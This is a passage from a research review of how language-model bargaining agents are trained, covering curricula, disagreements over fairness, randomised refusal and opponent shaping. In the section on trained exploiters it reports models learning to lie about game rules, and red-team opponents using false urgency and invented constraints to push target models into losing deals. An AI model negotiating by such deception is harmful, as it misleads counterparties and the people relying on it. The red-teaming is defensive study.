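Results on easy-to-hard training conflict. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), a language model learned reasoning tasks better in easy-to-hard order than in random order, and worst in hard-to-easy order. A schedule that adapted to the model did best. But in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave every schedule the same amount of training, 220,000 logic puzzles' worth, and found that mixing all difficulty levels from the start beat three easy-to-hard stages, which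 beat six. They used a very small model and ran each schedule once, but it is plausible, as they suggest, that new learning can overwrite old skills whenever the stage changes, and that the model uses part of its training budget to adjust.

Forgetting could be worse in bargaining than in puzzle-solving. Steps learned on easy puzzles are often needed on harder ones, whereas soft and tough partners reward opposite demands, so a last stage with only one kind of partner could undo what the agent learned from the other. Bergemann and colleagues saw a similar conflict between stages when they trained a bargaining model. The model learned to be selective about deals by imitating examples, but reinforcement learning then biased it towards closing them.

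The usual remedy is to keep training with earlier partners. ROTATE does this with its store of partners, and its agents did worse without the store in every task except the kitchen where cooks can work alone. MAESTRO guarantees each past opponent a minimum share of games. For example, if 20 per cent of games are split equally among ten opponents, the opponent with the highest regret gets 82 per cent of all games and the others get 2 per cent each.

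The share of earlier partners an agent needs to keep meeting depends on the learning rule. In the ten-unit game, the flexible bargainer's high opening remains worthwhile even if soft partners make up only 7 per cent of the pool. But group-relative training removes differences in stakes when each group of attempts faces only one kind of partner, so the agent may keep the high opening only if at least half of the groups face soft partners. Mixing partners within each group, or not dividing by the standard deviation, would give the large gain from soft partners more weight.

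Keeping old partners also takes up training time that could go to more useful ones. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that trained against their current selves did slightly better than those that trained against a pool of their past versions. The researchers suggest that the pool might still make agents more robust over a longer training run.

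## Independently trained agents with different ideas of a fair split

A designer can choose which partners an agent meets in training, and in what order, but many of the partners it meets in use will come from other developers. Those partners may be just as willing to make a deal but have learned a different idea of a fair one. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained agents separately to see what happens when their ideas of fairness conflict.

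In the simplest game, two players each choose B or S at the same time. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 points and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. Both agreements are stable, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Which agreement is fairer depends on the standard of fairness.

| Standard | Score of B | Score of S | Recommendation |
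|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 5 | 4 | B |
| Payoff of the worse-off player | 1 | 2 | S |
| Nash product (one payoff times the other) | 4 | 4 | Toss a coin, for averages of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5 |

All three standards are impartial, in that swapping the players' names would not change the result. An agent that insists on B and one that insists on S can therefore each justify its choice by an impartial standard, but both earn nothing when they play each other. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

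Disagreement over what is fair doesn't arise in every bargaining game. If the two agreements paid 3–2 and 2–3, every impartial standard would recommend a coin toss, which would give each player 2.5 on average. Some demands also can't be defended as a different idea of fairness. For example, no impartial standard favours payoffs of 1–11 over 15–10. In the ten-unit game, 5–5 is the obvious fair split as long as a unit is worth the same to both sides. But if a unit is worth twice as much to the agent as to its partner, giving the agent all ten units maximises the total payoff, giving it 3⅓ equalises the payoffs, and giving it 5 maximises the Nash product.

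### Cooperation that fails with a different norm

The researchers used four games. The prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players gain by taking coins at each other's expense, have one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two were a repeated B-or-S game and a bargaining version of the Coin Game. In the bargaining version, each player can collect coins of its own colour alone, but the two must step on a shared coin together to collect it, and one of them benefits more from it. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total, but a more equal result requires letting the disadvantaged player sometimes take its own coin.

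The agents were trained in pairs by two methods. The first, a form of tit-for-tat, trains a pair to maximise a chosen welfare function (a standard of fairness written as a formula) and gives each agent a policy for punishing its partner when it detects cheating. Some pairs learned to maximise their total reward, and others their total reward minus a penalty for inequality. The second method, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function. Each agent updates its policy by taking into account how the update will change its partner's next one.

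The researchers then tested each agent with its training partner and in cross-play. They used a score that favoured neither standard. A result counted as perfect if it was the best possible by either one, and as 0 if cooperation broke down.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents typically cooperated with independently trained partners too. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse with such partners when both had trained on the same welfare function, and much worse when the partner had trained on the other one. LOLA agents had the same problem in the B-or-S game, although nobody had given them a norm. Some runs settled on B and others on S, so what an agent treats as fair can depend on chance during training.

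The contrast is somewhat cleaner than it would be in practice, because the researchers discarded pairs that were trained to maximise the total in the B-or-S game but reached the equal outcome instead. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all LOLA pairs learned roughly equal outcomes, so pairing agents with supposedly different norms did little extra harm.

The tit-for-tat agents failed for different reasons in the two games. In the B-or-S game, an agent did not treat its partner's insistence as cheating, but it had no other way to respond, so it kept making its own choice. In the bargaining Coin Game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at a fairer result for cheating and punished it.

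These were small networks trained from scratch. Language models learn from much the same human writing, so they may start with more similar ideas of fairness. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) combined the choices of different models in 1,535 scenarios. Mixed pairs reached the highest total payoff in 57 per cent of cases, against 63 per cent for a model paired with itself. But in Battle of the Sexes, which is similar to the B-or-S game, mixed pairs did 6 percentage points better. Two copies of one model tended to hold out for their own favourite outcomes, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found the same problem in some models. So agents that share a habit of insisting can deadlock as much as agents that disagree about fairness.

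In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself, but it took 66.7 per cent as a buyer against other companies' models. Even a genuine norm of equal division can be inefficient when the two sides have different needs. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) examined such negotiations over shared resources. The models asked for identical quantities in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and in almost half of those, another division would have been better for the pair.

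### An agent with several acceptable norms

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner's behaviour fits another function in the set, the agent draws a new function at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in the set.

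In the B-or-S game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when they shared no norm. The table gives the scores for the bargaining Coin Game.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts only the highest total | Second player accepts only the less unequal outcome | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the less unequal outcome | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
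| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making one player flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91 or 0.69, depending on which player was flexible. Two agents with different norms scored 0.12 in one pairing and 0.92 when the norms were swapped, probably because each agent in the first pairing held the norm that favoured itself, while each in the second accepted less than its partner was willing to give. Conceding on both sides would not help in the B-or-S game, where two players who each choose the other's favourite also get nothing.

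If an agent switches norms at random and notices a mismatch after one round, it wastes an average of one round when it has two norms to choose from and nine rounds when it has ten. That is too slow for a short negotiation, where the agent would instead need to infer its partner's norm from the partner's offers.

These agents also knew each other's payoffs exactly, which let them distinguish disagreement from cheating. In a price negotiation, a seller who refuses $80 for a bicycle may have a reservation price of $85, may think $90 is fair, or may be bluffing, and the buyer can't tell which.

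### Why flexibility rewards insistence

An agent that accepts either norm ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness (cooperating with many kinds of partner) and exploitability. The table below illustrates the size of the trade-off in the B-or-S game, assuming that two flexible agents settle on B half the time and S half the time, and leaving out the rounds they lose while switching. Each cell gives player 1's average payoff, then player 2's.

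| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 accepts only S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts only B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Against a flexible agent, player 2's designer gains half a point by removing B from the acceptable set, and player 1's designer gains a full point by removing S. If both do so, their agents get nothing, so the designers are playing Chicken. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each builds the stubborn agent a third of the time, so one pairing in nine deadlocks.

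More skilful agents would still face the trade-off. Stastny and colleagues show that if each norm's policies are best responses to each other, agents that each hold out for their preferred norm can earn no more than they would by giving in. Player 1 can earn at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. If player 1 could get more than 2 by insisting on B against a partner that follows the S norm, it would do better to insist than comply, so the S norm would not be stable. An agent that earns more than this limit with a range of strangers must therefore be open to exploitation.

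The result can also be much worse than the ceiling. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, two agents that each follow a reasonable norm can still punish each other for the rest of the game.

### Conceding only some of the time

An agent can give way without making insistence profitable. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. In the post's example, a four-round prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation gives each player 12 points and mutual defection gives each 8. An agent that considers 12–12 fair should refuse an outcome of 9 points for itself and 14 for its partner, because accepting would reward the partner for demanding it. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for its partner, because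 the partner has gained nothing by having a different idea of fairness and both do better than 8.

Yudkowsky suggested that each side prepare a list of outcomes that get worse for both, such as 100–100, 98–99 and 96–98, and work down it until the two lists meet. But many negotiations have no outcome that is slightly worse for both sides. In those cases, refusing at random can have the same effect on average. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) notes that the 2013 post did not include random refusal, which Yudkowsky added later.

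*Ultimatum Game*, a page on the website Arbital, describes a randomised strategy for responding to unfair offers. One player proposes a split of $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts an offer of $4 slightly less than five-sixths of the time. The proposer keeps $6 when the offer is accepted, so they average just under $5 and would have done better by offering $5.

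The same rule repairs the flexible bargainer in the ten-unit game, which opened at 7 and always dropped to 3 after a refusal. A soft partner gets 3 by accepting and 6.3 if it bluffs and the agent gives way. Let c be the probability that the agent gives way after a refusal, and suppose that otherwise it breaks off the negotiation. Bluffing then earns 6.3c on average, so it doesn't pay as long as

c ≤ 3/6.3 ≈ 0.48

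At that limit, soft partners have no reason to refuse, so the agent earns 7 from them. It earns 0.48 × 2.7, or about 1.29, from tough ones. If half the pool is tough, the agent averages 4.14, compared with 3.5 for never conceding and 2.7 for always conceding once soft partners have learned to bluff. It also earns more than it would by asking everyone for 3, until tough partners make up 70 per cent of the pool.

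The drawback is that the agent deadlocks with about half of the truly tough partners. It can reduce these deadlocks by opening with a smaller demand, because soft partners then have less to gain from bluffing.

| Opening demand | Highest safe chance of conceding | Deadlock with tough partners | Average earned, half-tough pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.48 | 52% | 4.14 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 21% | 3.57 |
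| 3 | (no concession needed) | 0% | 3.00 |

*Ultimatum Game* reports Stuart Armstrong's proof that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because no bargaining rule can always reach an efficient outcome and also give the parties no reason to misstate their preferences.

The rule works just as well for an agent with an unreasonable idea of its fair share. It protects an opening demand of 7 as effectively as an even split. A participant in the discussion *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* (2026) illustrates this with a responder who uses the same kind of formula to hold out for $8 of the $10. Randomising limits the damage from disagreement, but the parties still have to decide what is fair.

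### Breaking off and starting again

The calculation assumes that the agent ends the negotiation. If it only repeated its demand for 7, a bluffer could accept a round later and still get 2.7. Bluffing would then earn 6.3c + 2.7(1 − c), and the highest safe value of c would fall from 48 to about 8 per cent. The agent would average 3.61 in the half-tough pool, barely more than if it never conceded.

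Readers of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* found a related weakness. Suppose a responder accepts a 9–1 split half the time and otherwise accepts only a fair offer. A proposer can ask for 9 first and offer 5–5 if that fails, so the proposer averages 7 and the responder averages 3. The post's defenders suggest haggling until the other side makes its final offer and only then deciding at random. But a partner may return with a better offer for honest reasons, such as losing its alternative, and an agent that refuses to reopen talks will miss that deal.

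The rule can harm honest partners in another way. *Ultimatum Game* applies the limit even to a machine programmed to refuse anything below $9, since people would otherwise build such machines. It makes an exception for obstacles nobody designed, such as a field with a poor harvest. A seller with genuinely high costs is closer to the field than to the machine, but a buyer usually can't tell whether the costs are real. A buyer following the rule would therefore reject half of its deals with such sellers without deterring anyone.

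### What a training pool would teach instead

Ordinary reinforcement learning would push an agent away from this rule. Once a partner has refused the demand for 7, conceding earns 2.7 and breaking off earns nothing, whether the partner is tough or bluffing. If the agent concedes in four of eight attempts and breaks off in the other four, group-relative training gives conceding an advantage of 1 and breaking off −1, so the probability of conceding will rise past 0.48 towards 1. Holding out benefits the agent only later, when soft partners give up bluffing, and the reward for a single negotiation doesn't include that benefit.

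Letting the partners learn as well would not be enough. Once soft partners had learned to bluff, the agent would do better to ask for 3 straight away, and training could easily end there. To favour the randomised rule, a designer could let partners adapt to each version of the agent and score the agent only afterwards, or reward it for its total over many negotiations with the same learner. (Training agents to retaliate, which the next section covers, relies on similar long-run effects.)

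Partners would also be slow to learn that bluffing earns less than accepting. If the agent concedes 45 per cent of the time, a bluff earns 2.84 on average, compared with 3 for accepting, but any single bluff earns either 6.3 or nothing. A partner would need about 1,400 bluffs before the difference reached twice its standard error. If the agent conceded only 30 per cent of the time, 27 bluffs would be enough, but the agent would deadlock with 70 per cent of tough partners.

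At 45 per cent, bluffing becomes profitable again once about 5 per cent of the agents a partner might meet always give way, if the partner cannot tell which ones they are. *Ultimatum Game* suggests that this could explain why people are harsher than the rule requires. In one experiment, people accepted $4 of the $10 79 per cent of the time, close to the 83 per cent the rule allows, but accepted $3 only 45 per cent of the time, when the rule allows 71 per cent.

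A simpler approach is to tell partners the rule. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, who ran a risk-analytics team, gave a manager a list of the chances of staying in the job: 100 per cent after the top performance rating, 90 per cent after an average one, and less for anything worse. After an average rating, the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The designer of a trained agent could publish the probability, have separate software make the random draw, and use training only for the rest of the negotiation. Partners would still have to believe that the agent will walk away when the draw requires it.

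### Renegotiating after a clash

Even a published rule deters only partners that adjust to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that a partner may refuse to adjust for the same reason the agent does, since adjusting to the other side makes an agent exploitable. The essay adds that even very capable agents may bargain differently because they developed among different populations. Varied training pools at different companies could thus cause the disagreement that each company hoped its own pool would prevent.

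Researchers have more recently tried to make clashes between demands less harmful without settling what is fair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) consider agents that can read each other's code. Each keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash and both agents are programmed to renegotiate, each proposes outcomes that would be better for both than deadlock. They carry one out if their proposals match. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program.

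The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three researchers work, describes the guarantee in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) as ensuring that no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully given in. Two agents that both demand 7 of the 10 units would then get at least 3 each. Under Stastny and colleagues' argument, 3 each is also the most that two unexploitable agents can earn when each holds out for its own norm.

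However, making a clash less harmful may encourage larger demands. A soft partner that used to accept 3 would now lose nothing by demanding 7. In the worst case, two agents that would have split the units 7–3 end up with 3 each and waste the other 4. The agenda therefore includes finding conditions under which agreeing to renegotiate would not lead either side to demand more.

The guarantee also requires agents to verify each other's commitments, which is much easier with a short program than with a neural network. The agenda's plans for today's language models are more modest and include testing whether models make commitments that would rule out renegotiation later. In the agenda's work so far, current models have mostly been poor at reasoning about the idea.

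## Training agents so that exploiting them does not pay

Like random refusals and published rules, training an agent to respond to its partner's behaviour over many rounds can make bluffing unprofitable, because a partner who takes advantage of the agent soon earns less. Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to produce such an agent because it ignores how the agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) changes the learning rule to include this effect, then trains other agents to exploit the resulting ones.

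### Why greed wins in Trust-and-Split

Their main test is a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two language models divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Both send a message, then simultaneously ask for a number of coins. A player who asks for x coins when the partner asks for y receives

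10x / max(10, x + y)

so if both ask for all ten, each gets five. The software then reveals both hands and both requests, which exposes any lie before the next round.

The players earn the most combined points if they tell the truth and give every coin to whoever values it more. Each has the winning hand half the time, so each averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, so they average 27.5. Conceding in this game means asking for few coins with the losing hand, hoping the partner will do the same when the hands change.

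In any single round, a player scores more by being greedy. A player with the losing hand gets 5 points by asking for all ten coins and nothing by asking for none, although its partner loses 50 as a result. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains agents to take that small gain. Retaliation in later rounds could outweigh the gain, but the agent never experiences retaliation if its partner has not learned to retaliate. Once both players are greedy, an agent that gives up its coins simply loses 5 points.

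Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with a version of GRPO, and all of them became greedy, including in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and in Split No-Comm, a game about dividing hats, books and balls in which the players know each other's values and send no messages. Some models were fairly cooperative at first but stopped cooperating during training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands, then asked for every coin.

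### Crediting the agent for what its partner learns

The alternative learning rule, Advantage Alignment, comes from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. In the version for language models, training makes the agent's words in round t more likely if the following credit is positive and less likely if it is negative:

Cₜ = Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Aₜ is the agent's advantage in round t and Bₜ is its partner's. To estimate them, the software runs a group of games with the same sequence of hands and compares each player's rewards from round t onwards with the average in the other games. The bracket is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds weighted more heavily because γ is less than 1. β sets the weight of the new term, and if β is zero the rule is ordinary reinforcement learning.

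Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent's advantages in the first two rounds were 0.2 and 0.3. In round 3 the bracket equals 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.432. If the agent gives up its coins in that round, its own advantage is −0.1 and its partner's is 0.4. The credit is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.432, or about 0.06, so training reinforces a concession that ordinary reinforcement learning would discourage. If the first two advantages had been −0.2 and −0.3, the bracket would be −0.432 and the credit about −0.26, so training would discourage the concession.

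| Agent's move in round 3 | Credit in ordinary training | Credit after two good rounds | Credit after two bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the coins | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.26 |
| Ask for all of them | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.26 |

The agent therefore learns to help a partner after good rounds and to hurt it after bad ones. Duque and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and chooses a move more often the more reward it expects from that move. The reward the partner expects from being generous depends partly on how the agent treats it afterwards, so rewarding generosity and punishing greed changes the partner's expectations and therefore its behaviour.

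The rule requires the partner's rewards during training, but the trained agent uses only what it sees in the game. Piche and colleagues found that when the weight β was too large, an agent could raise its credit by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

Researchers call this approach opponent shaping. It began with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced LOLA, a method that trains an agent to maximise its reward after its partner's next learning step. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for pairs that ignored each other's learning. The result surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). But LOLA assumes that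 its partner is not also shaping it, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" and tries to correct. The computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. *LOQA* (2024) influenced the partner's expected rewards instead of simulating its learning, and Advantage Alignment reduced that idea to one extra term. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA and LOQA contain versions of the same term.

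### Tit-for-tat between language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times in each game. For comparison, they trained greedy agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, and unconditional cooperators with a reward equal to both players' total. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with the partner's average in brackets.

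| Agent | With its own copy | With an unconditional cooperator | With a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 (17.5) | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 (50.6) |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 (37.1) | 26.2 (30.0) |

A partner that is always greedy earns 30.0 against the Advantage Alignment agent, and one that always cooperates earns 37.1, so a partner does better by cooperating than by trying to exploit the agent. The 30.0 is about what a greedy partner would earn if the agent cooperated in the first round and was greedy in the other nine. In one published game, the agent asked for everything after its partner had been greedy, then conceded again once the partner did.

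Two of the eight runs ended in mutual greed, which pulled the average down to 41.6. If the agents in those runs earned 27.5 with their own copies, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. These two runs may also explain much of the agent's apparent advantage over unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, though, the agent did exploit the cooperators, earning 134 points a round to their 103.

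Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either splitting game. During training, the agent played a past version of itself in half of its games, on average. Without these partners, its average score in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, the level of mutual greed, but its score in Trust-and-Split hardly changed. Past versions alone were not enough, because agents trained with them but without the new term stayed greedy in all three games. Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without explicit shaping by using a pool of partners that included random strategies, so past versions of the agent may not have been varied enough to have that effect.

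The method is also fragile. In all three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3, the model ended up producing malformed text. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the original Advantage Alignment result in the prisoner's dilemma and failed in all six runs. They had to rebuild the experiment because its code was not public, so their version may have caused the failures.

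### Opponents trained to find a weakness

To test whether the agents could be exploited, Piche and colleagues froze them and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new 7-billion-parameter models against them in Trust-and-Split.

The exploiter's first opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The exploiter did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps its rewards began to rise as the larger model's fell, and the gap kept widening. It had learned to misstate the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. These results are averaged over three runs. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, an exploiter began to succeed after about 150 steps.

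In eight runs against the Advantage Alignment agents, the exploiters gained no such advantage and learned to cooperate. Their cooperation matters as much as their failure to exploit, because a greedy agent would also have resisted them but would have left both sides with only about 27.5 points.

The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B isn't quite fair, because the Advantage Alignment agents had practised this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. Some of the agents' resistance to exploitation may come from knowing the rules well, which would make false claims about scissors less effective. Training an exploiter against the model that had only been told to play tit-for-tat would help separate the benefit of retaliating from the benefit of practice.

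A trained exploiter is a harder test than hostile personas, such as the begging and insulting sellers that Liu and colleagues used. It can discover tactics that the tester would not have thought to write into a persona's prompt.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, measured how much difference this makes in bargaining. Two models had up to ten turns to split 100 units, and each had a private cost of 30, which left a surplus of 40. One model was the fixed target. A search program, which was not told what tactics to use, repeatedly rewrote the other model's instructions, tested the new versions, and kept those that made the most profit.

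Before the search, the opponent earned an average of 20 to 22 units from each of six target models, about half the surplus. Afterwards, it averaged 65 against GPT-OSS-120B. That is more than the surplus, so the target accepted an average loss of 25 when it could have walked away at no loss. GPT-5.2 resisted best, but the opponent's average still rose from 20 to 39. Each figure comes from only 20 negotiations, and the GPT-5.2 figure is very uncertain. Even so, a test with the original opponent would have suggested that all six models split the surplus about evenly. The successful opponents relied mainly on false urgency, invented constraints and misleading accounts of the rules.

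Wang and colleagues then had each target summarise its worst defeats as a short list of warnings, which they added to its prompt. Against the same opponent, GPT-OSS-120B went from losing 25 units to gaining 7, still short of the 20 it would have gained from an even split. Most of the published results use the original opponent, which was optimised against the target before it had the warnings. In preliminary tests with newly optimised opponents, most of the improved targets still did well, but a minority needed further rounds of correction.

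### Exploiters that were not strong enough

The exploiters that failed against Advantage Alignment were small models trained with the same learning method that had produced simple greed, so they may have missed a profitable strategy. Foerster and colleagues had the same concern about their early test of LOLA, in which a more elaborate version gained nothing by trying to exploit the basic one. They thought an adversary that searched more widely might succeed.

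Trust-and-Split probably has at least one small weakness. Every game lasts ten rounds, so an ideal exploiter would cooperate for nine and ask for everything in the last, when retaliation is impossible. With the losing hand this gains it 5 points, an average of only 0.25 points a round over the whole game. The gain is small enough that an exploiter could easily fail to learn the tactic, and a reader could easily miss its effect on a graph of average rewards.

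### Why retaliation is harder in ordinary bargaining

Trust-and-Split makes retaliation unusually effective. A partner that is greedy with the losing hand gains 5 points. If the agent retaliates by asking for everything in the next round, the partner loses 50 points when it has the winning hand and nothing otherwise, an average loss of 25. Greed therefore lowers the partner's average score even if the agent retaliates only a quarter of the time. The agent loses no points in the round when it retaliates, and may gain 5.

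In the ten-unit game, a soft partner gains 3.3 units from a successful bluff. The agent could punish the bluff by refusing to deal the next time they meet, but the partner would lose only 3 units and the agent would lose 7. One refusal would not deter the bluff, and the agent would lose 14 units by refusing twice.

The agent would also have to know that the partner bluffed. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, but reservation prices usually stay secret. The splitting games don't test whether an agent can avoid deadlock, because the software scales down incompatible demands and always divides the items.

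Many negotiations also happen only once. A one-round game has no earlier advantages to add up, so the new term disappears and Advantage Alignment becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If a long haggle over a single price is rewarded only for the final deal, the advantage estimator used here gives every turn an advantage with the same sign. The agent's past advantages then don't show separately whether its partner conceded early on. Advantage Alignment would probably need a series of deals with the same partner, or some way of valuing individual offers.

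Another open problem is how these agents behave with partners that also retaliate. Piche and colleagues paired each Advantage Alignment agent with its own copy but reported no games between agents from separate runs. Two such agents might differ in what they treat as greed and keep punishing each other. Stastny and colleagues showed that this can happen between agents with different norms.

The 2026 follow-ups have not closed these gaps. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the version of Advantage Alignment for more than two agents to investment, not bargaining. Lee and colleagues worked with simple repeated games and trained the learning rule itself, so that an agent starting from a random policy would earn as much as possible while it learned. The agent could observe the other player's moves but not that player's policy or rewards.

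In the prisoner's dilemma, their agent cooperated with copies of itself in 93 per cent of rounds. Against a learner that did not attempt shaping, it earned 3.96 points a round and its partner earned 0.90, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each 3. Opponent shaping can therefore produce exploiters as well as agents that resist them.

Lee and colleagues also trained exploiters against the rule and added them to its pool of training partners, as in PSRO. The exploiters could see the agent's current policy before choosing their own, which made them demanding opponents. The extra training reduced exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144 in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but made no clear difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

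Their results in Chicken are the closest to bargaining. A rule trained in Chicken learned to give way to hardliners and averaged 2.11 points a round in a tournament. A rule carried over from the prisoner's dilemma usually did not give way to them and averaged 1.81. But a new exploiter earned 0.885 points a round more than tit-for-tat would have against the first rule, and only 0.020 more against the second.

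## Rewards that separate good concessions from bad ones

An agent trained with well-chosen partners in a sensible order can still learn to concede badly if it gets the same reward for good and bad concessions. Bergemann and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained bargaining models in April 2026. They had first held a tournament among five leading models from 2025, and its results show why rewarding an agent for conceding slowly would not fix the problem.

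Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 600 products. The table covers the 400 products for which some price suited both sides. "Conceded per round" is the average fraction of the remaining distance to its reservation price that a model gave up each round.

| Model | Buyer: conceded per round | Buyer: share of surplus | Buyer: deals | Seller: conceded per round | Seller: share of surplus | Seller: deals |
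|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 47.2% | 98.0% | 55% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 44.9% | 96.7% | 43% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 34.1% | 94.0% | 52% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 35.1% | 94.4% | 50% | 49.6% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 24.3% | 86.4% | 54% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

The buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got the smallest share and the fewest deals. But OpenAI's o3, which took the most surplus and closed the most deals in both roles, conceded slowest as a buyer and fastest as a seller. It had more room to concede as a seller because it opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. If o3 were selling the bicycle that cost its owner $60, it would open at about $182. One average concession would lower its price to $115, slightly below the other models' opening prices, and a second would lower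 it to $85.

A reward for slow concession would therefore have ranked the best seller last. Tabacof and Joglekar chose not to score individual moves for a related reason, which is that any such score builds in the strategy the agent is supposed to learn through training. The alternative is to score the final outcome, but it is hard to decide what a bad deal, a good deal and no deal should each be worth.

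### Gains that reinforcement learning erased

Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then bargained against a frozen GPT-4.1 under group-relative training, with eight attempts at each negotiation. The reward was

R = 0.5 × (valid format) + 0.5 × (commands that run) + 0.5 × (consistency) + (share of surplus)

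where each term runs from 0 to 1. The consistency term penalises an agent for accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already rejected. The share of surplus counts as 0 if there is no deal.

The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 when a deal was possible. Multiplying the deal rate by the average share per deal gives roughly the surplus earned per negotiation.

| Model and role | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
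|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70.0% × 0.224 = 0.157 | 86.3% × 0.408 = 0.352 | 69.8% × 0.204 = 0.142 |
| 8B seller | 80.0% × 0.325 = 0.260 | 70.3% × 0.606 = 0.425 | 78.3% × 0.317 = 0.248 |
| 14B buyer | 97.3% × 0.233 = 0.227 | 71.8% × 0.448 = 0.321 | 95.5% × 0.220 = 0.210 |
| 14B seller | 97.3% × 0.394 = 0.383 | 49.3% × 0.580 = 0.286 | 99.0% × 0.402 = 0.398 |

Imitation raised the share of surplus in every row, nearly doubling it in most, but usually led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but erased the gains in surplus share. Results were similar with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that neither stage had used.

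Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which pushes the agent to close deals in training because a deal can earn something and walking away always earns nothing. That account fits the 14B seller, which earned more surplus per negotiation once it closed more deals. It doesn't fit the other three rows, where the agent earned less of the surplus it was rewarded for and, in the 8B buyer's case, also closed fewer deals.

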